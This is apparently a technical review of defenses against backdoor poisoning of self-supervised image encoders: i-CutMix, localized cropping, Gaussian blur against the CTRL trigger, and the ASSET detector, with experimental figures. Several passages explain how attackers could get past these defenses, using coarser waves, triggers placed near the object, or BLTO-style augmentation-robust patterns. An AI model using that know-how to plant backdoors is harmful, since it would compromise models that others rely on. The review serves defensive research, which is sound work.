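i-CutMix lowered the number of false positives by 82% to 86% in every row. Because this share hardly varies, stronger attacks leave more behind. At a poison rate of 1%, the 434 remaining false positives are still 16 times the normal number. Tejankar and colleagues accordingly describe i-CutMix as suppressing the backdoor without fully removing it.

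The effect of i-CutMix also varied widely between target classes. With BYOL, it reduced the count for "goose" from 3,391 to 288, but the count for "gas mask" fell only from 2,722 to 932, and "laptop" stayed at 356. The "laptop" attack was the weakest of the ten with BYOL, so there was less to remove, but 356 is far above the normal 33. With MoCo-v3, where the attack on "laptop" was much stronger, i-CutMix reduced the count from 2,172 to 366.

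A developer who uses only i-CutMix never learns whether an attack took place, because the method does not identify poisoned images. It also makes these images harder to find, because PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues therefore trained an encoder without i-CutMix, used it to filter the data, and then trained the final encoder with i-CutMix on the remaining images. With MoCo-v2, the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poisoned images, so they used the dataset they had filtered with MoCo-v3. This means the PatchSearch result in the MoCo-v2 row depends on a second, more vulnerable encoder, while the i-CutMix result does not.

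Combining the two defenses helps most when the filter misses poisoned images. With MoCo-v3 and "laptop" as the target, PatchSearch alone left 93 false positives, and the two together left 31. Filtering may also be less reliable than the table suggests. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 at a poison rate of 0.5% in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*. Attacks still succeeded 4.8% of the time on average, and 24.5% of the time when the target was "laptop".

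Tejankar and colleagues also tested MAE, which trains an encoder to fill in hidden parts of an image instead of aligning two views, but they did not train it with i-CutMix. They compared an undefended MAE encoder with a MoCo-v3 encoder defended by both i-CutMix and filtering, after fine-tuning each on labeled images. With 1% of the labels, triggered images produced 98 false positives with MAE and 17 with MoCo-v3. With 10%, they produced 40 and 11. The comparison provides little evidence about i-CutMix itself, since the defended encoder also used filtering.

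### Covering the trigger is not enough

The pasted rectangle sometimes hides the trigger, but that seems to explain little of i-CutMix's effect. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with MoCo-v3 and the Rottweiler class, where the undefended attack produced 1,412 false positives and i-CutMix reduced them to 268. When they replaced the pasted piece of another image with a black rectangle, the count was 1,333, and with a rectangle of random noise it was 1,480.

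A black rectangle hides the trigger as often as a pasted piece of another image does, so hiding the trigger cannot explain why pasting weakens the backdoor. This also casts some doubt on Borgnia and colleagues' explanation for labeled training. Random cropping already removes the patch from many views, yet over 200 epochs the patch still appears often enough for the encoder to learn it. Pasting seems to work because the pasted piece has real content. The encoder then trains on views in which a small region comes from a different image than the rest, so a small region, including one with a trigger, becomes a less reliable clue.

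Tejankar and colleagues give a similar explanation, that pasted crops push the encoder to use the whole image. To test it, they took encoders trained on clean data, cut the most influential small region out of each training image, and pasted it onto other images. They then counted how many of those images moved into the cluster the region came from. i-CutMix lowered the sum of each class's highest count by 71% with BYOL and 45% with MoCo-v3. Small regions clearly lost influence, but this can't fully explain the defense, because i-CutMix stopped slightly more of the attack with MoCo-v3 than with BYOL.

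The defense also worked without the mixed label. When Tejankar and colleagues kept the pasted crops but treated the main image as the only right answer, false positives fell further, from 268 to 104. A likely reason is that recognizing the pasted crop no longer reduces the encoder's loss, so a trigger inside it only interferes with the task. But they tested this on a single target class, and the mixed label improved clean accuracy.

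### How localized cropping separates the trigger from the object

The CorruptEncoder attack relies on pairs of views in which one shows only the target-class object and the other shows only the trigger. Zhang and colleagues, who designed it, also proposed localized cropping, a defense that aims to prevent such pairs.

How often they occur depends on the layout. Let p₁(s) be the chance that a square crop of side s lies entirely within the object, and p₂(s) the chance that another crop of the same size contains the whole trigger and none of the object. If all crop sizes up to the largest possible, S, are equally likely, the chance of such a pair is

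$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

For example, a poisoned image might be 400 pixels wide and 200 high, with the object filling the left half and a 40-pixel trigger in the middle of the right half. A crop with sides of 100 pixels can start at any of 300 horizontal positions, and 100 of them keep it within the object, so p₁ is 1/3. The other crop contains the trigger but not the object if it starts within a 60-pixel range horizontally (out of 300) and a 60-pixel range vertically (out of 100), so p₂ is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The product of p₁ and p₂ is 4%, and either view can be the one with the trigger, so about 8% of the pairs at this crop size link the object to the trigger.

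Over all crop sizes up to 200 pixels, about 4.5% of pairs would show the object in one view and the trigger in the other. Because 650 poisoned images produce 130,000 pairs over 200 epochs, even this small share would amount to nearly 6,000 pairs.

Localized cropping takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by a fraction δ, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. If δ is 0.2 and applies to the side length, a 100-pixel crop becomes a 120-pixel region, and a second crop of the same size can shift by at most 10 pixels horizontally or vertically. In the example, a crop that shows only the object starts no further right than pixel 100, and one that shows only the trigger starts at pixel 220 or beyond. These starting points are at least 120 pixels apart, so the chance of such a pair drops from 8% to zero.

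Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of localized cropping with ImageNet100-B as the downstream task. At δ = 0.2, CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, the same as without an attack. The success rate of an improved version of the attack fell from 97.8% to 0.8%. Unlike i-CutMix, localized cropping also noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

CorruptEncoder's success rate rose steeply with δ, from 0.8% at δ = 0.1 to 17.1% at 0.3 and 84.1% at 0.5. The simple calculation does not predict this, because at δ = 0.5 a 100-pixel crop can still shift by only 25 pixels. But real crops vary in size and shape, and pairs in which one view shows the trigger with part of the object probably also help plant the backdoor. A defender therefore cannot work out a safe δ from geometry alone.

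Cropping from the important part of an image does not protect against the attack as well as keeping the crops close together. Zhang and colleagues also tried ContrastiveCrop, which finds that part and crops from it. The attack still succeeded on 90.8% of triggered images, because the selected part contained both the object and the trigger.

Making every crop large also keeps the views alike. Chen and colleagues tested this against their own attack, Noisy Alignment, which joins a target-class picture to an unrelated picture with a trigger. They required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, so any two crops share at least 60% of it. The attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy dropped much further than with localized cropping. Two ways of preventing mismatched views stopped two different attacks, which is good evidence that both attacks depend on mismatched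 views.

### Which triggers get past each defense

i-CutMix needs the trigger to be small compared with the rest of the view, but it matters less where the trigger is. Localized cropping needs the trigger to be far from the target-class object, and the trigger's size matters less.

The patch attack does not meet the condition for localized cropping. Its trigger sits on a picture of the target class, so two nearby crops tend to show both the patch and the class or, if they miss the patch, only the class. Localized cropping could even make this attack stronger, because Saha and colleagues found that it needs the trigger in both views. If a random crop contains the patch half the time, two independent crops both contain it a quarter of the time, but two nearly identical crops both contain it almost half the time. Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against the two versions of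 CorruptEncoder, so their results don't measure this effect. An attacker who expects localized cropping could also move the trigger closer to the object.

i-CutMix greatly weakened the patch attack, but it is less clear how well it would work against CorruptEncoder, because Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of defenses. The mixed view can still show the object while the unmixed second view shows the trigger, and the loss still pulls the two together with weight λ. But i-CutMix would also paste the trigger into unrelated images, making the trigger a less reliable clue.

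Larger patches are another gap. Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge that their defense assumes the patch is smaller than the objects of interest. They tried patches of up to 100 pixels on a side, and images with five patches each, but tested only PatchSearch on them.

Neither defense has an obvious way to stop a frequency trigger, because the trigger covers the whole image. Pasting a rectangle leaves it in the rest of the view, and any two crops contain it, however close together they are. Borgnia and colleagues' experiments with labels suggest the same. They also tested Witches' Brew, which makes faint changes across whole training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen picture. CutMix lowered the attack's success rate only from 90% to 75%, while mixup, which had done little against the patch, lowered it to 45%.

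## Can blurring stop triggers spread over the whole image?

A frequency trigger survives pasting and localized cropping, but blur can weaken or remove it. In experiments by three research groups, adding Gaussian blur to the augmentations cut the CTRL attack's success rate by more than half, and in some cases to about chance level. Blur works against CTRL largely because the attack uses very fine patterns. It hardly affects coarser patterns, and some attacks with whole-image triggers succeed even when training includes blur.

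### Why crops and flips leave the trigger in place

Any image is a sum of waves, each of which makes brightness or color rise and fall at regular intervals across the picture. Long waves carry broad areas such as the sky, and short waves carry edges and fine texture. In the color channels, CTRL strengthens two short waves, which Li and colleagues number 15 and 31. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, and wave number n completes n/2 cycles across it, so one cycle spans 4.3 pixels for wave 15 and 2.1 pixels for wave 31.

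Li and colleagues used crops covering 20% to 100% of the image's area. Even the smallest square crop, about 14 pixels wide, contains more than three cycles of wave 15. Enlarging that crop to full size makes each cycle about 2.2 times as long, but the wave stays just as regular. A flip only swaps the wave's peaks and troughs.

Color changes damage the trigger more than blurring does, because the trigger is in the color channels. Li and colleagues converted a random fifth of all views to gray, which removes most of the trigger. About 36% of positive pairs therefore had at least one gray view, but the other 64% still had the trigger in both views, and the attack worked.

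### How blur weakens a wave

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against Backdoor Attacks On SSL* (Satpathy, Nilaksh and Rajwade, 2024) adds Gaussian blur to these augmentations and draws its strength at random each time. (SSL is short for self-supervised learning.) The defender needs no base set. The paper also proposes classifying grayscale copies of test images, but this happens after training and leaves the backdoor in the encoder.

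Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with the nearest ones counting most. Its strength σ is the standard deviation of the weights, measured in pixels. Let x be a clean image, r the pattern that the attacker adds, and y = x + r the poisoned image. If k stands for the blur's weights and ∗ for the averaging, then

$$k * y = k * (x + r) = k * x + k * r$$

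A blurred poisoned image is thus the blurred clean image plus a blurred trigger. For a wave with u cycles per pixel horizontally and v vertically, the share of its strength that remains after blurring is

$$G_\sigma(u,v) = \exp\left(-2\pi^2\sigma^2(u^2+v^2)\right)$$

CTRL's waves have the same frequency in both directions, so for wave 15, u and v are both 15/64, or 0.234. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −0.54 and 58% of the wave remains. With σ = 1, the exponent is −2.17 and 11% remains. If one view of a poisoned image gets the weaker blur and the other gets the stronger, the trigger is five times as strong in the first view. The table also includes wave 31 and, for comparison, a much longer wave that CTRL does not use.

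| Wave number | Length of one cycle | Share left at σ = 0.5 | Share left at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (not used by CTRL) | 16 pixels | 96% | 86% |
| 15 | 4.3 pixels | 58% | 11% |
| 31 | 2.1 pixels | 10% | 0.01% |

Cropping can make blurring less effective. SimCLR crops the image and enlarges the crop before blurring, which stretches the wave. If the crop is half as wide as the image, wave 15 doubles in length, and a blur with σ = 1 leaves 58% of it instead of 11%.

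### What blur did to CTRL

Satpathy and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.4% of CIFAR-100, which is 10% and 40% of the target class. They trained SimCLR and BYOL encoders for 800 epochs and also report results for SimSiam, which resembles BYOL but has no slow-moving average network. They classified each test image by its nearest neighbors in the embedding space rather than training a classifier. They counted attack successes across the whole test set, including images of the target class, so even a complete defense would leave the success rate at chance level.

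Chen and colleagues independently tested CTRL, a baseline for their own attack, on CIFAR-10 with and without blur. They used about 2,500 poisoned images and trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. They give the poison rate as 0.5%, but 2,500 images are 5% of CIFAR-10. Each cell of the table shows the attack success rate without blur, then with blur.

| Training method | Satpathy and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Satpathy and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
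|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 83.6% → 35.5% | 95.5% → 39.0% | 81.1% → 22.0% |
| BYOL | 91.3% → 19.2% | 92.9% → 15.0% | 67.9% → 13.4% |
| SimSiam | 59.4% → 15.5% | 86.8% → 40.6% | 68.5% → 13.4% |
| MoCo v2 | not tested | not tested | 40.1% → 11.2% |

In the experiments by Satpathy and colleagues, blur lowered the attack's success rate by 53% to 84% of its original value, slightly less than the 60% to 85% they state. Clean accuracy rose. But the backdoor clearly survived in several settings. On CIFAR-100, the remaining success rates were 15 to 41 times what chance would give. All these results come from a single target class, and the effect of other defenses has varied a lot between classes.

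Chen and colleagues found that less of the attack's effect remained after blurring than Satpathy and colleagues did, although they used five times as many poisoned images. With three of the four training methods, CTRL's success rate fell close to chance. Chen and colleagues may have used stronger or more frequent blur, but we can't check because Satpathy and colleagues don't report their range of strengths or how often they applied blur.

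On larger images, blur seems to remove the CTRL backdoor completely. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained SimSiam on ImageNet-100 with the same four augmentations as Li and colleagues, and CTRL succeeded on 35.6% of triggered images. Adding blur reduced this to 1.0%, the rate expected by chance. Chen and colleagues, whose standard augmentations include blur, measured rates between 0.1% and 4.7% on ImageNet-100 with four training methods.

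Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a 28.8% success rate for CTRL with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, which does not fit well with the 1.1% that Chen and colleagues found at the same poison rate. Differences in blur could explain the gap, but so could the choice of target class or the strength of the trigger.

### Does the trigger vary too much, or is it just too weak?

Satpathy and colleagues attribute the effect to the blur's random strength, which makes the trigger vary between views and between images. According to them, the trigger is otherwise easy to learn because it looks nearly the same every time. They add that CTRL clips pixel values to the permitted range, so the pattern it actually adds already depends slightly on the image, and that blur amplifies this dependence.

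The last part can only be true in a relative sense. Gaussian blur never strengthens a wave, so a blur of fixed strength can't increase the difference between the patterns in two images. It can only shrink what the patterns share by a larger factor than it shrinks their differences.

Another result from Satpathy and colleagues gives the broader idea some support. They tested FIBA, an attack that blends an image's low-frequency amplitudes with those of another picture, so the added pattern differs in every poisoned image. With SimCLR, its success rate was no better than chance even without blur, at 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on CIFAR-100. A trigger that varies this much may well be impossible to learn. But FIBA was developed for supervised learning on medical images, and it could have failed here for other reasons.

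Random blur changes the trigger much less than FIBA does. It mainly changes the strength of two fixed waves, which encoders seem to tolerate well. CTRL succeeds even though the standard augmentations used against it include random changes in color saturation, which multiply the strength of a color pattern by 0.6 to 1.4. CTRL also works better with a test-time trigger up to five times as strong as the one in the training data, which would not happen if the encoder had learned the pattern at only one strength.

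The more likely explanation is therefore that blur simply weakens the trigger. In the formula that Li and colleagues use to explain CTRL, the pull between trigger and target class grows with the trigger's share of the embedding, as long as that share is not too large. Blur reduces this share in most views. Varying the blur strength at random may also help, but probably less.

Satpathy and colleagues don't report two experiments that would settle whether blurring works by weakening the trigger or by varying its strength. One would blur every view equally, which weakens the trigger without varying it. If the attack then fails as often as it does with random blurring, the randomness is unnecessary. The other would leave the images sharp and multiply the trigger in each view by a random factor that averages one, so the trigger varies but is no weaker on average.

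Li and colleagues tested adding Gaussian noise to the training images as a possible defense. CTRL kept a high success rate with noise levels of up to 16 on the 255-step scale of pixel values. At 25, its success rate fell to 16%, and clean accuracy dropped by 2.1 points. Noise leaves the trigger at full strength and only makes it harder to pick out, so the attack's success seems to depend on how clearly the trigger stands out. Li and colleagues point out that the defender does not know the trigger's strength and so cannot tell how much noise is enough. A defender choosing how much to blur the images has the same problem.

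### Why some of the backdoor remains

Random blur leaves some views almost sharp. If it affects half of all views, a quarter of the positive pairs have no blur in either view. Training on 500 poisoned images for 800 epochs then includes about 100,000 pairs in which the encoder can still match the trigger at full strength.

The effect would then resemble that of a lower poison rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL's success rate was 85% at a poison rate of 1%, close to 50% at 0.5%, and roughly 24% at 0.1%. Satpathy and colleagues measured 35.5% with blur, which is between the last two figures. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained for different lengths of time and used different classifiers, but it suggests that a defender could lower the success rate further by blurring every view and setting a minimum blur strength.

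The remaining success rates may also understate the risk, because an attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time. A stronger trigger might still work on an encoder that has learned the association only weakly. Satpathy and colleagues do not report how encoders trained with blurring respond to stronger triggers.

### Triggers that blur leaves intact

An attacker could get around blur by using longer waves. In the earlier table, a blur that leaves wave 15 with 11% of its strength leaves wave 4 with 86%. To weaken wave 4 to 11%, the defender would need a σ of nearly 4 pixels, which would destroy most of the content of a 32-pixel image. Li and colleagues note that lower frequencies make CTRL more effective but also easier to see. They chose high frequencies to keep the trigger hidden, but an attacker who expects blur could accept a more visible trigger.

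None of these papers tests CTRL with longer waves against blur. FIBA uses long waves, but it failed even without blur, so its low success rate with blur (10.1% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR) is not evidence for or against the defense. Patch triggers are a better test, because a colored square consists largely of long waves. Satpathy and colleagues found that blur barely changed the patch attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, which went from 17.3% to 17.4% with SimCLR and from 17.6% to 16.4% with BYOL. On CIFAR-100, the success rate fell by about four points with each method.

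An attacker can also design the trigger to survive augmentation. BLTO, the attack of Sun and colleagues, uses a small network to add a faint pattern to each image, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the 255-step scale. To train this network, the attacker repeatedly simulates the victim's pretraining on poisoned data and then adjusts the pattern so that images with the trigger end up close to the target class even after augmentation. In the ImageNet-100 test where blur reduced CTRL to chance, BLTO succeeded 98.6% of the time without blur and 99.1% with it. The target class was "nautilus", and the pattern contained tentacle-like shapes much coarser than CTRL's waves. Sun and colleagues think this is why neither cropping nor blur removes it.

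Part of BLTO's success, however, does not depend on poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, BLTO's trigger made encoders trained on clean data assign 80% to 90% of images to the target class, which no training-time defense against poisoning can prevent. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam and blur, they measured a success rate of only 31.6%, or 23.1% after correcting for the trigger's effect on a clean encoder, which is still far above chance. They used half the poison rate and a smaller network than Sun and colleagues, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

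Chen and colleagues also tested their attack, Noisy Alignment, with a faint pattern blended into the image instead of a patch. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the success rate rose from 82.3% with the patch to 88.2% with the blended pattern. Training apparently included blur among the augmentations. A defender would probably have to restrict the crops to stop this version too.

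## How does ASSET separate poisoned from clean images without labels?

Cropping, pasting and blur each leave some triggers intact, so a defender may still have to find the poisoned images. Ranking all the images by the ordinary contrastive loss works badly. Pan and colleagues' detector, ASSET (Active Separation via Offset), instead trains a separate network to give poisoned images a high loss and clean images a low one. In their self-supervised experiments, ASSET found 89% to 99% of the poisoned images and usually flagged fewer than 1% of the clean ones. But it needs a base set of clean images that resemble the training data. Three other groups that ran it in different settings also measured far more false alarms.

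### Two training steps that cancel on clean images

In each round, ASSET lowers a loss on some base-set images and then raises the same loss on some images from the suspect dataset. Most suspect images are clean and resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel on them. Triggers appear only in the suspect data, so nothing pushes the loss on poisoned images back down.

Let D_b be the base set, D_s the suspect dataset, f the detector network and L the loss. ASSET looks for network weights that minimize

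$$\frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b} L(f(x)) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} L(f(x))$$

Suppose that a share ε of the suspect images is poisoned, that clean images have the same average loss C in both sets, and that poisoned images have an average loss P. The expression then becomes

$$C - \left[(1-\varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon P\right] = \varepsilon\,(C - P)$$

Changes that affect the loss on all images equally cancel out, so training can reduce the expression only by raising the loss on poisoned images above the loss on clean ones.

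Pan and colleagues found that optimizing both parts at once was unstable, so ASSET alternates between them. They observed that alternating is stable but left the theoretical analysis to future work.

The loss has to work without labels. The detector produces k numbers for each image, as a classifier with k classes would, but the numbers do not have to stand for anything. The loss is their variance:

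$$L_{\mathrm{var}}(f(x)) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f(x)_i - \overline{f(x)}\right)^2$$

Here f(x)ᵢ is the i-th output and the bar marks the average of all k outputs. If the detector has ten outputs and all of them are 1, the output is flat and the loss is 0. If one output is 10 and the other nine are 0, the average is still 1, but the output is peaked and the loss is (9² + 9 × 1²)/10, or 9. The detector is trained to give flat outputs on the base set and peaked outputs on the suspect data. It can do both only by responding to something that occurs in the suspect data but not in the base set, ideally the trigger.

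When labels are available, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss for the raising step because it gives good results sooner. They ran most of their tests of ASSET's design in labeled training, so most of those tests used this loss.

### Why one loop is not enough

This simple version struggles at low poison rates because of the factor ε in the formula. At a rate of 1%, the difference between poisoned and clean images is multiplied by 0.01 in the objective. A batch of 128 suspect images contains 1.3 poisoned ones on average, and more than a quarter of such batches contain none. Chance differences between the clean images in the two batches can easily outweigh the trigger's effect.

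Attacks that take many epochs to work cause another problem because the detector must also train for longer. A large network can then memorize the base set, giving its images flat outputs and every suspect image a peaked one. Clean suspect images then have a high loss too, so the loss no longer separates them from poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues name CTRL as one of these slow attacks, which agrees with the earlier finding that contrastive training learns poisoned images at about the same pace as clean ones.

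In labeled training on CIFAR-10, the simple version failed at a poison rate of 5%. Against BadNets, an attack that uses a patch and false labels, it flagged 39.0% of the poisoned images and 37.3% of the clean ones, hardly better than guessing. At a poison rate of 20%, it flagged 96.6% of the poisoned images and only 0.8% of the clean ones.

### Picking out a poison-rich part of each batch

Both problems would disappear if ASSET could raise the loss on poisoned images only. The defender does not know which images those are, but even a rough guess helps. If half of the selected images are poisoned instead of 1%, the useful part of the objective becomes 50 times as large. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that selects the most suspicious images in each batch.

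The inner loop uses an encoder that the defender has already trained on the suspect data, so the encoder contains the backdoor. It computes embeddings for a batch of base-set images and a batch of suspect images. The loop then trains a network M on these embeddings to output 0 for base-set images and 1 for suspect ones, with a loss of −log(1 − M) for each base-set image and −log M for each suspect image. M has only two layers and 128 hidden units, which makes it harder for M to memorize individual images.

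M cannot classify every image correctly as suspect or base-set, because most suspect images look just like base-set images. Suppose the two batches are equally large, and some region of the embedding space contains s suspect images and b base-set images. If M gives every image in that region the same output, its loss is lowest when that output is s/(s + b). This is about 0.5 in a region with only clean images, where s and b are about equal, and 1 in a region with only poisoned images, where b is 0.

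Contrastive training often produces regions that mix poisoned and clean images, because the embeddings of poisoned images overlap with those of the target class. If half of the suspect images in a region are poisoned, s is twice b and the best output is 0.67. That is a weaker signal than 1, but it still ranks these images above most clean ones. The inner loop doesn't have to find every poisoned image, so partial overlap is less of a problem than for a detector that relies on the embeddings alone.

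The number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch, so ASSET cannot select a fixed number from each. It rescales M's results with a statistic called adjusted outlyingness, which measures how far a value lies from the middle of its batch and accounts for lopsided distributions. It then selects images that score at least 2.

The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Train an encoder on the whole suspect dataset in the usual way.
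2. Draw one batch from the base set and one from the suspect dataset.
3. Update the detector to lower the variance loss on the base-set batch.
4. Embed both batches with the encoder from step 1, and train M to output 0 for base-set images and 1 for suspect images.
5. Select the suspect images with an adjusted outlyingness of at least 2.
6. Update the detector to raise the variance loss on the selected images only.
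7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of rounds.
8. Compute the detector's loss on every suspect image. Set aside the half with the highest losses, and fit a normal distribution (a Gaussian) to the rest.
9. Flag every image whose loss is so high that the fitted distribution's density there is below 10⁻⁶.
10. Delete the flagged images and pretrain a new encoder on the remainder.

With the inner loop, detection of BadNets at a 5% poison rate rose from 39.0% to 99.5%. The false-positive rate fell from 37.3% to 5.2%, according to the table that compares the two versions. (The main results give 0.55% for what seems to be the same experiment.)

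### Where to draw the line

Step 8 relies on ASSET's assumption that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the dataset. If the detector has worked, the half with the lowest losses then contains only clean images, and the defender does not have to guess the poison rate. A more obvious method is to fit two normal distributions to the losses, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, but this tends to split the clean images into two groups because poisoned images are rare.

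Pan and colleagues say the cutoff keeps more than 99.99% of the images that follow the fitted distribution. It probably keeps a somewhat smaller share of the clean images, because the lower half of a distribution has a lower average and a smaller spread than the whole. For example, if clean losses followed a normal distribution, the cutoff would be about 2.3 standard deviations above their true average, and about 1% of the clean images would lie beyond it. Real losses are not exactly normal, but Pan and colleagues measured false-positive rates of a similar size, mostly between 0.1% and 0.7%.

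### Results on self-supervised encoders

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET with SimCLR, MoCo v3, BYOL and MAE, which fills in hidden parts of an image. For each dataset, they used 1,000 random test images without labels as the base set. The attacks were the checkerboard patch, the colored square and CTRL, as in their tests of older detectors. On CIFAR-10, they trained SimCLR encoders for 600 epochs and then a linear classifier on the embeddings. On ImageNet-100, they used vision transformers.

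The table shows ASSET's true-positive rate for each attack and the success rate of CTRL without a defense, with ASSET, and with an encoder trained on clean data.

| Dataset and method | Checkerboard found | Colored square found | CTRL found | CTRL success, no defense | With ASSET | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.5% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 81.4% or 61.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
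| CIFAR-10, MoCo v3 | 91.3% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 56.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 95.9% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 97.2% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 15.9% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 95.7% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100, MoCo v3 | 92.5% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 23.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 90.5% | 88.6% | 97.4% | 40.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
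| ImageNet-100, MAE | 97.8% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 30.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

ASSET's false-positive rate was at most 0.73% on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet-100. After filtering with Beatrix, the best of the older detectors against CTRL, the attack still succeeded 16.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

A small effect of the attack remains. The clean encoders' success rates on CIFAR-10 are far below the 10% expected from random guessing, apparently because Pan and colleagues count only test images from other classes, which a good classifier rarely assigns to the target class. The 4.4% success rate with BYOL is almost four times the clean encoder's rate. In that test, ASSET missed 27 of the 500 poisoned images (5.4%). On ImageNet-100, the remaining rates are low but still four to seven times those of the clean encoders.

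The patch attacks were weak on CIFAR-10 even without a defense. With SimCLR, the classifier assigned 404 of roughly 4,500 images with the checkerboard patch to the target class. ASSET reduced this to 100, compared with 79 for a clean encoder. With MAE, the attack barely worked, producing 83 such errors compared with 70 for a clean encoder. ImageNet-100 is a better test of ASSET against patches. With BYOL, ASSET reduced the errors on roughly 2,000 checkerboard images from 290 to 11, close to the clean encoder's 7.

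ASSET found more than 90% of the patches on CIFAR-10 even though the encoders had hardly learned them. The filter PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor. ASSET probably doesn't because its detector trains on the images themselves and can learn to recognize a patch that the encoder mostly ignores. The encoder's embeddings only need to make the inner loop's choices slightly better than random.

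The number of detector outputs had little effect on how many poisoned images ASSET found. Pan and colleagues normally set it to the number of classes, which a defender with unlabeled data may not know. Against CTRL with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, ASSET found 93.2% of the poisoned images with 5 outputs, 97.4% with 10, 95.2% with 100 and 92.6% with 1,000. The false-positive rate rose to 2.8% with 1,000 outputs, so a defender should probably avoid using a very large number.

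### Numbers that do not agree

The paper gives two success rates for CTRL without a defense in the same SimCLR experiment, 81.4% in one table and 61.4% in another. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the attack still succeeded 81.3% and 81.4% of the time after filtering with Spectral Signatures and Spectre, which found almost none of the poisoned images. Li and colleagues also measured a similar success rate, 85.3%, in their own tests at the same poison rate. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the success rate after filtering with ASSET is 2.47% in both tables.

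The poison rate of the patch attacks on CIFAR-10 was almost certainly 5%, although different tables give it as 0.5% and 5%. According to the appendix, Pan and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, or 2,500 images, and the results for Spectral Signatures confirm this. Spectral Signatures appears to have flagged 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned images, it would have flagged 3,750, nearly all of them clean, which gives the reported false-positive rate of 7.9%. With 250 poisoned images, the rate would have been about 0.8%. The 0.5% may be the poisoned share of the target class, written as a fraction and mislabeled as a percentage.

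The correction means that Pan and colleagues did not test ASSET in self-supervised training on CIFAR-10 at any poison rate below 1%. In labeled training, they tested it with only 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.05%. ASSET missed none of the BadNets images and four of those from Blended, an attack that overlays a faint picture, but the raising step can use the labels in labeled training. CTRL still has some effect on SimCLR encoders at a poison rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, and it is unknown whether ASSET would find them.

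### How good does the base set have to be?

The base set can be small. Pan and colleagues varied its size in labeled training on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a 5% poison rate. ASSET found 99.5% of the poisoned images with 1,000 base images, 98.9% with 100, and 98.2% with 10, one per class. The false-positive rate rose from 0.55% to about 1%.

ASSET depends on the base set resembling the suspect data. When Pan and colleagues took the base images from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, detection hardly changed, at 98.6%. With STL-10, which has mostly the same kinds of objects but comes from another source, detection fell to 87.3% and the false-positive rate rose to 3.2%. With photographs of traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones. ASSET amplifies any difference between the two sets, and the difference between traffic signs and animals is much more obvious than a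 small patch.

The base set also has to be almost completely free of poison. The detection rate dropped from 99.5% to 85.4% with one poisoned image among 1,000, to 78.7% with five, and to 0.2% with ten. When the base set contains poisoned images, the lowering step trains the detector to give images with the trigger a flat output, which works against the raising step.

A defender therefore cannot draw the base set at random from the suspect data. If 1% of that data is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 images contains ten poisoned ones on average, the number that made ASSET useless in this test. Pan and colleagues suggest screening the images by hand or with software. People could remove pictures with a visible patch, but they would probably miss CTRL's trigger. Images from a source the attacker could not have reached, such as photographs taken by the defender, would be safer, but they may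 look different from images on the web.

*DEFUSE* objects that clean data from the same distribution as the training data is typically unavailable. Pan and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiments because standard datasets come with a clean test set from the same source. Their tests with other base sets suggest that an imperfect match is acceptable as long as the images show similar things, but they ran these tests only in labeled training and with an easily detected patch.

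### False alarms in independent tests

Most datasets are probably not poisoned, so a detector should also avoid flagging clean data. When Gao, Peng and colleagues ran ASSET on a clean copy of CIFAR-10 in labeled training, it flagged 37% of the images, or about 18,500 (*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, 2025). They point out that ASSET assumes the dataset is poisoned.

A plausible explanation is that, even without a trigger, the inner loop selects the images in each batch that look least like the base set. These would be clean but unusual images, and the outer loop would keep raising their loss. The variance loss would then separate typical images from unusual ones. If a third of the dataset is flagged, a defender might suspect that the detector has found no trigger, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether this sign is reliable.

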